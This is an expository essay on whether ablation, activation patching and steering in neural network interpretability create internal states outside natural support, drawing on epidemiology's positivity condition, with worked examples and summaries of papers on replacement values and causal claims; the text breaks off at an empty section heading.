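# Out-of-support counterfactuals and causal claims in interpretability

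## Ablation, patching and the overlap condition

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what each part of a neural network does and how the parts combine to produce its outputs. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which a researcher changes some internal quantity while the network is running, lets the rest of the network continue, and records how the output changes. If the network stops giving the right answer when one part is disabled, the researcher concludes that the part played some role in producing it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare this to lesion studies in neuroscience, where the loss of an ability after damage to a brain region counts as evidence of what that region did.

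Networks are much easier to experiment on than brains because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and set every internal value with perfect precision. But researchers can also set values that the network would never produce from any text. Many standard experiments do this, and it is not obvious that the network's behaviour under those conditions shows how it works the rest of the time. Epidemiologists often face a similar problem when they want to learn what a treatment would do for people who never receive it. They call the condition that rules this problem out positivity, or overlap.

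### How a transformer passes activations along

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token position as having a running total, called the residual stream, which begins as the token's own vector. Each layer computes something from the total and adds the result back in. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the original vector and everything that earlier layers have added at that position.

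A layer consists of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the residual stream of one token and writing to the stream of another. The MLP, a small network of neurons, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer converts the final total into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

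Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the network predicts the next token from the residual stream at the position of "in". The vector for "in" initially contains no information about the Colosseum, so at least one attention head must move that information from an earlier position before the network can predict "Rome".

An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the network computes, such as the output of one attention head. A site is the place where a researcher changes an activation, specified by layer, token position and component. Each layer adds its output to a shared total, so every later layer receives the altered total as input, and attention heads can carry the change to later positions. Elhage and colleagues note that information added to the total persists unless another layer deletes it.

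### Ablation, patching and steering

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list three pieces of information in the Colosseum prompt: it is an English sentence, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the sentence states a fact about a location. Interventions differ in how many of these they disturb.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with an uninformative value. On the Colosseum prompt, a researcher might set the output of one MLP layer to zero and check whether the network still prefers "Rome". Other common replacements are the activation's average over many inputs and random noise. If the network no longer prefers "Rome", ablation doesn't show whether the layer processed the landmark specifically or may only have processed English in general.

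Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. For example, a researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of an MLP layer. The researcher then runs the network on "The Colosseum is in", replaces that layer's output with the saved one, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts share their language and grammar but differ in the landmark, so a shift in the answer points to the landmark as the cause. Researchers usually repeat this layer by layer to find where the effect is largest.

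Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations or scales a feature, an activation direction that researchers associate with some concept. A researcher might add a "France" vector to the residual stream while the network processes the Colosseum prompt, and see whether the output changes to "Paris".

All of these fit one piece of notation. Let h be the activation that the network computes naturally at a site, h′ the value that the researcher puts there, and f the rest of the network, from that site to whatever output the researcher measures. The measured effect is

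f(h′) − f(h).

In zero ablation, h′ is 0. In patching, h′ is the value of h from the other prompt. In steering, h′ = h + αv, where v is the chosen vector and α sets the strength.

Researchers often measure the output by the logit difference, which is the logit of one candidate answer minus that of another. Suppose the unmodified network gives "Rome" a logit of 14 and "Paris" a logit of 10, for a logit difference of 4. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so "Rome" is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as "Paris". If patching changes the logits to 11 and 12, the logit difference becomes −1, and the effect of the patch is −5. An intervention that raised both logits equally, perhaps by making any city name more likely, would not change the logit difference. The logit difference is therefore a good measure of how the network chooses between the two cities, but not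 of whether it answers with a city at all.

### Potential outcomes and positivity

Epidemiologists define the effect of a treatment through two potential outcomes for each person, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes this difference, because each person either gets the treatment or goes without. Researchers therefore estimate averages, most often the average treatment effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the average over a target population. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* that choosing the quantity to estimate, called the estimand, also determines which population the answer applies to.

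Outside a randomised trial, people who get a treatment usually differ from people who do not. They may be younger or healthier, for example, and a plain comparison of the two groups would credit the treatment with the benefits of youth. The usual remedy is to compare like with like. Let A be the treatment a person actually received (1 or 0) and Z the person's covariates, meaning background characteristics such as age and sex. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, write the average outcome under treatment a as

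E[Y(a)] = Σ E[Y | A = a, Z = z] × Pr(Z = z),

where the sum runs over every covariate pattern z. In words: within each pattern, take the average outcome among the people who received a, then weight it by that pattern's share of the population. The formula depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which holds that among people with the same covariates, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. It also depends on consistency, which holds that the outcome seen in a person who received a is that person's Y(a).

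And it depends on positivity. For every pattern z that occurs in the target population, and for each treatment a,

Pr(A = a | Z = z) > 0.

Suppose a pattern z occurs in the population but nobody with that pattern can get the treatment. Then E[Y | A = 1, Z = z] is an average over no one, so it and the sum that contains it are undefined, no matter how large the study is.

A structural violation of positivity occurs when a treatment is impossible, or nearly impossible, for some people. The stroke primer *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke, who are generally not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs under current guidelines. Zivich and colleagues cite penicillin for patients with a penicillin allergy. Doctors sometimes give it to these patients by mistake, so the probability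 of treatment is slightly above zero. For this reason, Zivich and colleagues define positivity as a probability of treatment above some small positive threshold.

A practical violation occurs when people of a certain kind could have received the treatment, but by chance none of those in the sample did. *On Adaptive Propensity Score Truncation in Causal Inference* (Ju, Schwab and van der Laan, 2017) retells an example from Westreich and Cole's 2010 commentary *Positivity in practice*. In a small observational study of whether daily aspirin protects against heart attacks, no one aged 31 to 35 was taking aspirin. People that age can take aspirin, and a larger study would probably have found some who did, but this one contained no information about aspirin's effect on them.

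Researchers cannot tell from the data alone which kind of violation has occurred. Zivich and colleagues show this with an invented sample in which one covariate pattern contains 15 treated people and no untreated ones. The sample could come from a population in which such people always get the treatment, or from one in which each of them has a 1% chance of going without. They call the researchers "unlucky" in the second case, but with 15 people and a 1% chance each, the untreated cell would be empty about 86% of the time. Researchers need background knowledge to decide between the two explanations, and the answer matters in practice because more data can fill the cell only if it is empty by chance.

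### A table with an empty cell

In an invented study of 1,000 people, the outcome is a heart attack within ten years, and age is the only covariate that matters.

| Age group | Treated people | Risk if treated | Untreated people | Risk if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 (600 people) | 300 | 10% | 300 | 20% |
| 60 or over (400 people) | 0 | no data | 400 | 40% |

Of the 300 treated people, 30 (10%) had heart attacks, compared with 220 (31%) of the 700 untreated people. Most of this 21-percentage-point gap arises because every older person is in the untreated group, so ignoring age would be a mistake.

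We can compare treated and untreated people in the younger group, where the treatment lowers the risk by 10 points. For the population as a whole, the untreated risk is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 28%. The treated risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × r, where r is the risk that the older group would have had with treatment. The table has no data on r, so any answer for all 1,000 people depends on an assumed value.

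Several assumptions look reasonable, and they disagree:

| Assumption about the older group | r | Treated risk, whole population | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment does nothing for them | 40% | 22% | −6 |
| Same fall in percentage points as in the young | 30% | 18% | −10 |
| Same odds ratio as in the young | 22.9% | 15.1% | −12.9 |
| Same halving of the risk as in the young | 20% | 14% | −14 |
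| Treatment harms them | 55% | 28% | 0 |

The three middle rows correspond to standard linear, logistic and relative-risk models, each without a term that lets the effect vary with age. All three reproduce the filled cells of the table exactly. A researcher who fitted one of them would get a single number for the population, and the software would not indicate that 40% of the population contributed nothing to the estimate of the treatment's effect.

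This error is extrapolation bias, the part of an estimate's error that results from extending a pattern beyond the data that support it. In the example, it equals 0.4 × (assumed r − true r). If the researcher assumes 30% and the truth is 36%, the estimate is −10 points instead of −7.6, a bias of −2.4 points. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) uses the term for one of four components of the bias in a causal estimate. The other three come from omitting relevant covariates, adjusting for consequences of the treatment, and adjusting badly within the range of the data.

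King and Zeng also prove that the risk grows with distance. Take two models that give about the same prediction at the centre of the data, x*, and whose slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. At another point x, their predictions can differ by up to roughly

(L₁ + L₂) × (distance from x to x*).

This is an upper bound, so two models may still agree far from the data, but the data do not force them to. Confidence intervals give little protection, because the usual ones are calculated as if the model were right. King and Zeng give the example of a regression in which one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income. The same equation implies that 50 more years would add $50,000. Nobody would believe that, but few cases are so easy to spot. King and Zeng also examined 5,814 country-years of political data, similar to the data political scientists had used for decades to estimate the effects of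 democracy. When they asked what would have happened if each autocracy had been a full democracy, and each full democracy an autocracy, 71.6% of the cases required extrapolation.

Once epidemiologists notice the empty cell, they can narrow the question to people under 60, reweight the sample or report a range of possible answers.

### The same gap inside a network

Patching can also create an empty cell, a combination of values that never occurs in the data. Suppose that at some site one number is high whenever the prompt mentions a French landmark, and another is high whenever it mentions an Italian one. In a large sample of prompts about single landmarks, each number is often high, but the two are never high together. If a researcher patches only the "French" number from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt, both numbers are high at once, even though each value is ordinary on its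 own, just as treatment and being over 60 were each ordinary in the study of 1,000 people.

A network's natural support for a given input distribution is the set of internal states that inputs from that distribution produce. An intervened state, meaning one that results from an intervention, may lie inside or outside that support. The distinction between structural and practical violations carries over fairly well. The violation is practical if the two numbers were never high together only because the sample contained no prompt such as "The Louvre and the Colosseum are in", in which case a wider sample would fill the gap. It is structural if no text makes the network produce that pair. Telling these apart is harder than in medicine, where a researcher can at least consult the treatment guidelines.

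Activations also make the problem worse in one respect, because they are continuous and a residual stream has hundreds or even tens of thousands of dimensions. Zivich and colleagues observe that once even one covariate is continuous, exact matches stop occurring, so collecting more data does not remove practical violations of overlap. For a network, overlap therefore has to mean that an intervened state resembles natural ones, and someone has to decide how close the resemblance must be.

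King and Zeng point out that a regression equation returns a prediction for any input, however absurd. A neural network likewise returns an output for any vector that a researcher puts into it. The comparison with epidemiology is imperfect, because the network's output is a real observation of what it does in the altered state, while the regression's prediction is only a guess. Extrapolation enters when the researcher treats that observation as evidence about the unaltered network. According to Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, causal interventions rest on the assumption that the states they create are realistic for the network, and researchers often don't test this. They point to experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Such an experiment shows how the network behaves with the feature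 at 15 times its value, but if the network never enters that state without intervention, it is unclear what the result shows about the states it does enter.

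## Stating what an intervention is meant to show

A researcher has to decide what an experiment should show before asking whether an intervened state is natural enough, because some claims hardly depend on overlap between intervened states and those the model normally produces. Multiplying a feature by 15, for example, undermines some conclusions but not others.

### Four claims from one patch

Suppose that patching one MLP layer's output from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt changes the network's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The researcher could then make any of these claims:

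| Kind of claim | In the example | Does it need overlap with natural states? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | This patch changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". | No |
| Control | People can change the network's answers about landmarks by editing this layer. | No, but the tests must resemble the conditions of use |
| Natural mechanism | When the network processes an ordinary sentence about a landmark, this layer supplies the city. | Yes, or else a reason to think the departure is harmless |
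| Prompt | Some wording would make the network place the Colosseum in Paris. | Overlap is weak evidence; only an actual prompt proves it |

The experiment itself establishes the effect claim, at least for the prompts in the test, however strange the intervened state was.

Control claims are about what people can do with the network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a steering vector that reliably shifts behaviour a "control handle". Deploying one pushes the network into the same unnatural states as the tests did, so it matters little that no ordinary text produces those states. But the tests must match the conditions of use, and often they don't. Joshi and colleagues cite steering vectors that become unreliable on new kinds of prompts, and edits to a model's factual knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question.

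The natural-mechanism claim is stronger, and most readers will infer it from a sentence such as "layer 5 retrieves the city". Joshi and colleagues warn that a vector that controls a behaviour may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut the network does not normally use. They add that a successful patch shows only that changing the component is sufficient to change the output. Other components might do the same job on ordinary prompts. Better overlap helps with the shortcut problem, but it doesn't establish whether the component is the only one that matters.

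Even a natural-mechanism claim can survive some departures from natural support. In a simple case from Grant and colleagues, the next step in the network multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and nothing else uses h. If the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and everything downstream stays the same, even if h + v is unlike any natural state. The departure is harmless for a claim about the multiplication's output, but it may not be for a claim about the individual products inside the multiplication, since v can change those even though the changes cancel in the sum. Grant and colleagues conclude that the claim must be specified before anyone can list the harmless departures.

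Prompt claims matter when someone wants to know what users could cause by typing. If steering makes a model reveal a password, its developer will want to know whether a user's message could do the same. The developer can confirm this by finding such a message, but a failed search doesn't rule one out. Even a proof that no prompt produces a given steered state, like those researchers have offered, would not rule out a prompt that leads to the same behaviour through a different state.

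### Determinism and the empty cell

The comparison with epidemiology runs into trouble as soon as we write it down. Let the treatment be the activation H at some site, and let the covariate be the whole prompt X. As Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out, a network has no randomness of its own: the prompt and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. (When a chatbot picks its words at random, it does so after computing the logits.) Without an intervention, then,

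Pr(H = h′ | X = x) = 1 if h′ is the activation that x produces, and 0 otherwise.

Positivity fails for any intervention that changes an activation, even a patch between two nearly identical prompts. A larger sample would not help, because a given prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", produces the same activation every time.

A researcher could condition on less than the whole prompt, perhaps only on the fact that it mentions a landmark. Activations vary considerably among such prompts, so positivity could hold again. But a prompt that produces a different value at one site also produces different values at many other sites, and any of those could explain a difference in the answer. This is confounding, which epidemiologists try to avoid by adjusting for covariates.

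One could object that interpretability researchers can ignore positivity because they can run any counterfactual they like. In the study of 1,000 people, nobody could go back and treat the 400 older ones. An interpretability researcher can run the same prompt with and without the edit and observe both potential outcomes, which no epidemiologist can do for a patient. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, argues that the difficulties of estimating counterfactuals are fundamental barriers only when researchers learn from observations. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) similarly argues that experiments usually satisfy positivity and exchangeability by construction.

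Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual about a particular run takes three steps: infer the background conditions of that run, make the change, and recompute the outcome under the same background conditions. They hold that patching performs only the second step, because researchers lack the structural model that the other two require. This seems too strict for claims about activations. The researcher has the weights, and in Asiaee's formulation the prompt is the only background condition, so rerunning the prompt with the edit in place amounts to all three steps. Their objection is stronger for claims about concepts, such as what the network would have answered if it had represented the landmark as French. Answering that requires knowing how activations correspond to concepts, which the weights alone don't establish.

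The objection is right that researchers can compute the effect of an edit exactly, but interpreting that effect is harder. Suppose two networks each have an activation, a, that lies between 2 and 6 on every natural prompt and averages 4. In network A, the logit difference always equals a. In network B, it equals a when a is at least 2 and stays at 2 when a is lower. On one prompt, a is 5.

| New value of a | Does a natural prompt produce it? | Effect in network A | Effect in network B |
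|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | Yes | −3 | −3 |
| 0 | No | −5 | −3 |

Every number in the table is exact, and the two networks respond identically to every value of a that ordinary prompts produce. Setting a to zero makes network A appear to depend on the activation more heavily than network B does, but the gap between −5 and −3 comes entirely from a range that neither network enters without intervention. In a real network the gap could be much larger if, for instance, the edit activated a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. A researcher who wants to know how the network uses a on ordinary prompts therefore needs overlap.

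### Removing a component is several treatments

The choice of replacement value resembles another problem in epidemiology, where one label often covers several treatments. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers who start continue for three months, others stop sooner, and some supplement with other food. "The effect of starting breastfeeding" on a baby's weight therefore depends on which of these the researcher means. Consistency may fail because the observed weight may not be the potential outcome that the question refers to.

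"Ablating the component" is just as loose. For network A above, on the prompt where a is 5, replacing a with zero has an effect of −5, and replacing it with the natural average has an effect of −1. Replacing it with a value from another prompt can have an effect anywhere from −3 to +1, depending on the prompt. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among the choices that researchers often leave implicit, along with the output measure and the reference distribution.

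*Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* discusses liver transplants, where the treatment has many versions because donor livers differ in quality, while going without a transplant has only one. The reverse is true in an ablation study, where the component's natural output on a given prompt is a single vector, but removing it has many versions because the researcher has to choose something to put in its place.

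An epidemiologist may not be able to tell from a medical record how long a mother breastfed, but an interpretability researcher who ablates a component knows exactly which value they substituted and can include it in the claim. Stating this value makes the effect well defined, but it doesn't make the intervened state natural. For example, a researcher can set a component to exactly zero even when no prompt produces that value.

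Setting a treatment also differs from having it come about. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* notes that consistency requires the outcome not to depend on how a person received the treatment. In a network, the equivalent assumption is safe if the researcher copies everything that later layers take as input, since those layers will then compute exactly what they would have on the source prompt. But if the researcher copies only one component's output, that vector is combined with different activations, and its effect may differ from its effect on the source prompt.

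### An average over declared interventions

Asiaee proposes a general way to make these choices explicit. The estimand is

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π,

where D is a declared distribution of inputs, Π is a declared distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1 that the researcher obtains by running input X under intervention I. In a patching experiment, Y might be the share of the original behaviour that a patch restores. If the logit difference is 4 on the original prompt, −2 on an altered prompt, and 2.5 on the altered prompt after the patch, then Y = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. Certified Interventional Fidelity, Asiaee's name for the framework, adds confidence intervals for θ that remain valid even if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good enough.

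In this framework, positivity applies to how the researcher samples interventions. To concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures, a researcher may sample from some distribution q instead of Π. Weighting each result by Π(I) / q(I) corrects for this, provided that q gives some probability to every intervention that Π does. Asiaee guarantees this by including some draws from Π. If 30% of the draws come from a distribution chosen to expose failures and the rest from Π, no weight can exceed 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43. But this condition concerns overlap between two distributions that the researcher chose, and neither has to resemble what the network does on its own. Asiaee draws the input X and the intervention I independently, so any intervention can be paired with any input, including inputs on which nothing like the resulting state would occur naturally.

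The choice of Π can change the answer a lot. Asiaee trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and built simplified versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer. In each trial, Asiaee ran the network on one image and replaced each retained unit's value, with probability p, with its value from a second image. Asiaee then made the corresponding change in the simplified network and checked whether both networks still predicted the same digit. Fidelity is the share of trials in which they agreed.

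| How the simplified network was made | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Fidelity at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activations vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units, using a fitted linear correction | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With p = 0.1, about 26 of the 256 units change, and a researcher could call the first network an excellent simplification. With p = 0.5, about 128 change, and the same simplification disagrees with the original on nearly a third of trials. The scoring rule also matters at p = 0.5, where fidelity was about 0.67 by one of Asiaee's three measures of disagreement and about 0.58 by another, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Up to p = 0.2, the three measures gave statistically indistinguishable results. Asiaee did not measure how far the mixed states lay from natural ones. Part of the drop in fidelity may reflect larger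 changes, so we can't attribute all of it to poor overlap with natural states.

The language-model experiment used GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". Asiaee tested circuits, here sets of 3 to 13 attention heads, by restoring their original activations during a run on an altered prompt. This recovered 95.9% to 97.2% of the original behaviour on average. After 2,000 runs, the more precise of Asiaee's two methods gave intervals of about ±0.5 percentage points. Asiaee reports no GPT-2 results for different ways of altering the prompt, so we don't know whether these figures would change as much as the MNIST ones did.

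No confidence interval could answer that question. For a number of runs n fixed in advance, the simplest interval that Asiaee gives has a half-width of

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the allowed chance of error. At δ = 0.05, a thousand runs give ±0.043 and a hundred thousand give ±0.0043. Nothing in the formula refers to where the intervened states lie. If Π consists of zero ablations that no prompt could produce, more runs will measure the effect of those ablations ever more precisely. Asiaee acknowledges the limit, describing the framework as a solution to estimation and not to identification, which asks whether the evidence could settle the causal question even with unlimited data. The paper recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions.

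Asiaee's basic guarantees require scores between 0 and 1, so a patch that "restores" 140% of the original behaviour counts as 100%. This clipping makes overlap harder to check. Asiaee defends it partly on the grounds that extreme values can come from out-of-distribution interventions. That seems to me a reason to report those values before clipping, since they may be the clearest sign in the data that an intervention is out of distribution.

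### How researchers word and defend their claims

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is association, such as the claim that certain activations predict that a model will refuse a request. The second is intervention, such as the claim that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The third is counterfactual, such as the claim that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it answered. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Sorting claims this way exposes many overstatements, but not the one in the example of networks A and B. Zero ablation and patching in a natural value are both interventions, so they are on the same rung, even though only the patch shows how the network treats values it normally produces.

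Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about 54% used language that a reader could take as stronger than the method allowed, or 47% under a more lenient reading of phrases such as "the circuit". These figures are uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation, and when seven models repeated it with identical instructions, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%. The scoring guide also puts "encodes" in the strongest category of claim, whereas Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Since they read the word in two ways, other researchers have probably been using it in both senses.

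Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to state the assumptions that connect a result to a causal claim, as well as word their claims carefully. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a performance measure, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and a single person coded them, so the counts do not estimate how common the practice is.

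A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no dedicated section, but it is weaker evidence on this point than the ten-paper audit, despite covering more papers. Its two coders worked only from titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper contains such a section. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

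Under Lin and Liu's proposed norm, authors should say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and list their assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they should provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it. They should also explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. One of the assumptions suggested for activation patching is "pathway exclusivity", meaning that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits. This is similar to overlap but narrower. Setting a to zero in network A activates no dormant circuits, but it still creates a state that no prompt produces.

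Lin and Liu expect the objection that interpretability is engineering and should not have to meet the standards of causal science. They reply that authors can avoid the requirement by avoiding causal language. Not every control claim should be exempt, however, because "editing this layer changes the answer" is also a causal claim, although its assumptions are fewer and easier to test. Lin and Liu also concede that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate.

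For the Colosseum experiment, a statement that met most of these demands might read as follows:

> We used sentences of the form "The [landmark] is in" for 500 European landmarks. In each, we replaced the output of MLP layer 5 at the last token of the landmark's name with its value from another of the sentences, chosen at random. We then measured the change in the logit difference between the two cities. We take the average change as evidence that this layer helps supply the city when the model processes such sentences. This assumes that the patched states resemble those that the 500 sentences produce naturally, and that the patch does not act through a pathway that is inactive on all of them. If either assumption fails, we claim only that the patch changes the answer.

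## Choosing a replacement value when a component is ablated

The measured effect of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the component's output, as network A showed. Researchers mostly use five kinds of value, which differ in what they remove and how they can fall outside natural support.

### Five replacement values

Suppose a component outputs 4 when a prompt names a French landmark and 10 when it names an Italian one, and half the prompts are of each kind. Let h(x) be the component's value on prompt x and h′ its replacement.

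| Ablation | Formula | In the example | What it removes | What it leaves | How it can leave natural support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | h′ = 0 | 0 | Everything the component adds | Nothing | Perhaps no prompt produces zero |
| Mean | h′ = E[h(X)] | 7 | Differences between prompts | The average output | The average may fall between the values that occur |
| Gaussian noise | h′ = h(x) + ε | 4 or 10, plus a random number | Part of the information about x | The rest of it | Random noise ignores the usual relations between dimensions |
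| Resample | h′ = h(X′), for a random prompt X′ | 4 or 10 | Information about x | Information about X′ | The value is natural, but its combination with the rest of x may not be |
| Optimal | h′ = a*, the constant that does least damage | Depends on later layers | Differences between prompts | Whatever a* conveys | Nothing requires any prompt to produce a* |

Zero ablation is the crudest of these options. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Mean ablation removes only the variation, while zero ablation removes both. If later layers rely on a constant offset from the head, zeroing the head disrupts them even if its output is the same for every prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

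The methods also differ in how far they move the activation. In the example, mean ablation always moves it by 3. Resampling moves it by 0 or 6, a root-mean-square change of 4.2, and zero ablation has a root-mean-square change of 7.6. In general, the root-mean-square change from resampling is √2 times that from mean ablation, because the original and resampled values both vary by prompt, while the mean is fixed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* gives this difference as the reason resampling did significantly more damage than the main ablation in seven of a vision model's 12 blocks, and significantly less in none.

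Adding noise differs from the other methods because h′ still depends on the prompt. Li and Janson (2024, *Optimal ablation for interpretability*) call this partial ablation, and use "total ablation" for any method whose replacement value is independent of the prompt. In one of their tests on factual prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%, which fell only to 12.3% after they added strong noise to the words that named the subject.

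Mean ablation can leak information too. If researchers average separately at each token position, the averages at the last positions come only from the longest prompts. If one prompt is longer than all the others, the average at its final token is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the late positions.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt that the component carried and later layers depended on. Spoofing is the harm caused by information that the replacement value inserts. That information can make the network process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it can conflict with the information from other components, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

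Li and Janson illustrate the difference between losing information and spoofing it with a classifier that receives only two inputs, x and x′, and relies on one component to tell them apart. The classifier is certain of one label on x and of the other on x′. They measure the damage from ablation by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If the classifier only lost the component's information, it should give each label a probability of 50%, and the divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from x′ during a run on x, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. Since x′ produces that value naturally, spoofing can occur even when the replacement value is within natural support.

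To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson choose the constant that changes the network's output least on average. With M(x) as the network's normal output and M(x, a) as its output when the component is set to a,

a* = the value of a that minimises E[KL divergence between M(X, a) and M(X)],

where X comes from the prompts for the task. They search for a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No total ablation can do less damage on average. Each one draws its replacement from some distribution that ignores the prompt, so its expected damage is an average over constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member.

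Li and Janson compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which consists of sentences like the Mary-and-John example. One method took replacement values from a matched prompt with different names.

| Replacement | Average damage (KL divergence) | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with the matched-prompt method |
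|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the typical component, using a better constant instead of zero removes about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of this excess damage to spoofing, since both constants remove the same information. The matched-prompt method does almost as little damage as the better constant for the median component, but more than eight times as much on average. The two methods must therefore give very different results for a minority of components, which account for much of the total damage.

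Li and Janson's attribution depends on the optimal constant not helping the network in some new way. They concede that the constant might activate mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task, and the measured damage would then understate what the network lost. They think a network is unlikely to have many such mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity.

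### Is the optimal constant a natural state?

The best constant need not be a value that the component produces on any input. In the two-input classifier it cannot be, because the best constant makes the classifier give an output between the labels, and neither input produces a value that does this. Li and Janson restrict each attention head's constant to directions in which that head can write. This excludes some impossible values, but it may still allow many vectors that the head doesn't write on any prompt.

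They argue that naturalness is the wrong test. A neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any change to it creates a combination of values that never occurs. Some of these changes are harmless because later layers process the old and new values the same way. Some natural values, like the one from x′, still cause spoofing.

This is a good defence of optimal ablation as a measure of importance, but weaker support for claims about the network's natural mechanism, since low damage doesn't show that the network reached its answer in the usual way. A researcher could repeat the search using only values from a sample of natural activations. The best of these cannot do less damage than a*, but if it does nearly as little, the conclusion does not depend on an unnatural constant. Even then, the value may be unnatural in combination with the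 rest of the prompt.

Later work has shown that a low average can mask frequent disagreement on a subset of prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) kept a published 26-head circuit for the IOI task and replaced the other heads' outputs with optimal constants. They trained these constants to match GPT-2 Small's full output distribution, including its mistakes. The circuit agreed with the model on nearly every prompt the model answered correctly, but on only 10% of those the model got wrong.

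### The same problem with a model's inputs

Zero, mean, noise and resample ablation all have precedents in research on feature importance, which measures how much a model relies on each of its inputs. A common method is to shuffle one column of the data and record how much worse the predictions become, which is resample ablation applied to an input. If the columns include age and height, shuffling may produce a three-year-old who is 180 cm tall, so the measured importance of height depends partly on the model's predictions for impossible combinations of age and height.

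Hooker, Mentch and Zhou argued in 2021 that permuting a feature in this way forces the model to extrapolate. Li and Janson also cite Hase, Xie and Bansal, who called this the out-of-distribution problem the same year. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of layered defences against malicious instructions to AI agents, explicitly connects its subject to ablation, because in both cases removing one part changes the inputs to the rest of the system.

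The statistical remedies are hard to apply inside a network. One is to refit the model without the feature, but this produces a different network from the one under study. Another is to draw the replacement from its distribution given all the other features, so that a three-year-old gets a plausible height. But if the other neurons in a layer almost determine a neuron's value, the draw will be close to the original value and the ablation will remove almost nothing. A third is to train the model to treat some value as neutral, for example by switching off components at random during training. Li and Janson warn that this makes the network more likely to spread each function over many components, which makes it harder to interpret.

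### When later components appear to compensate

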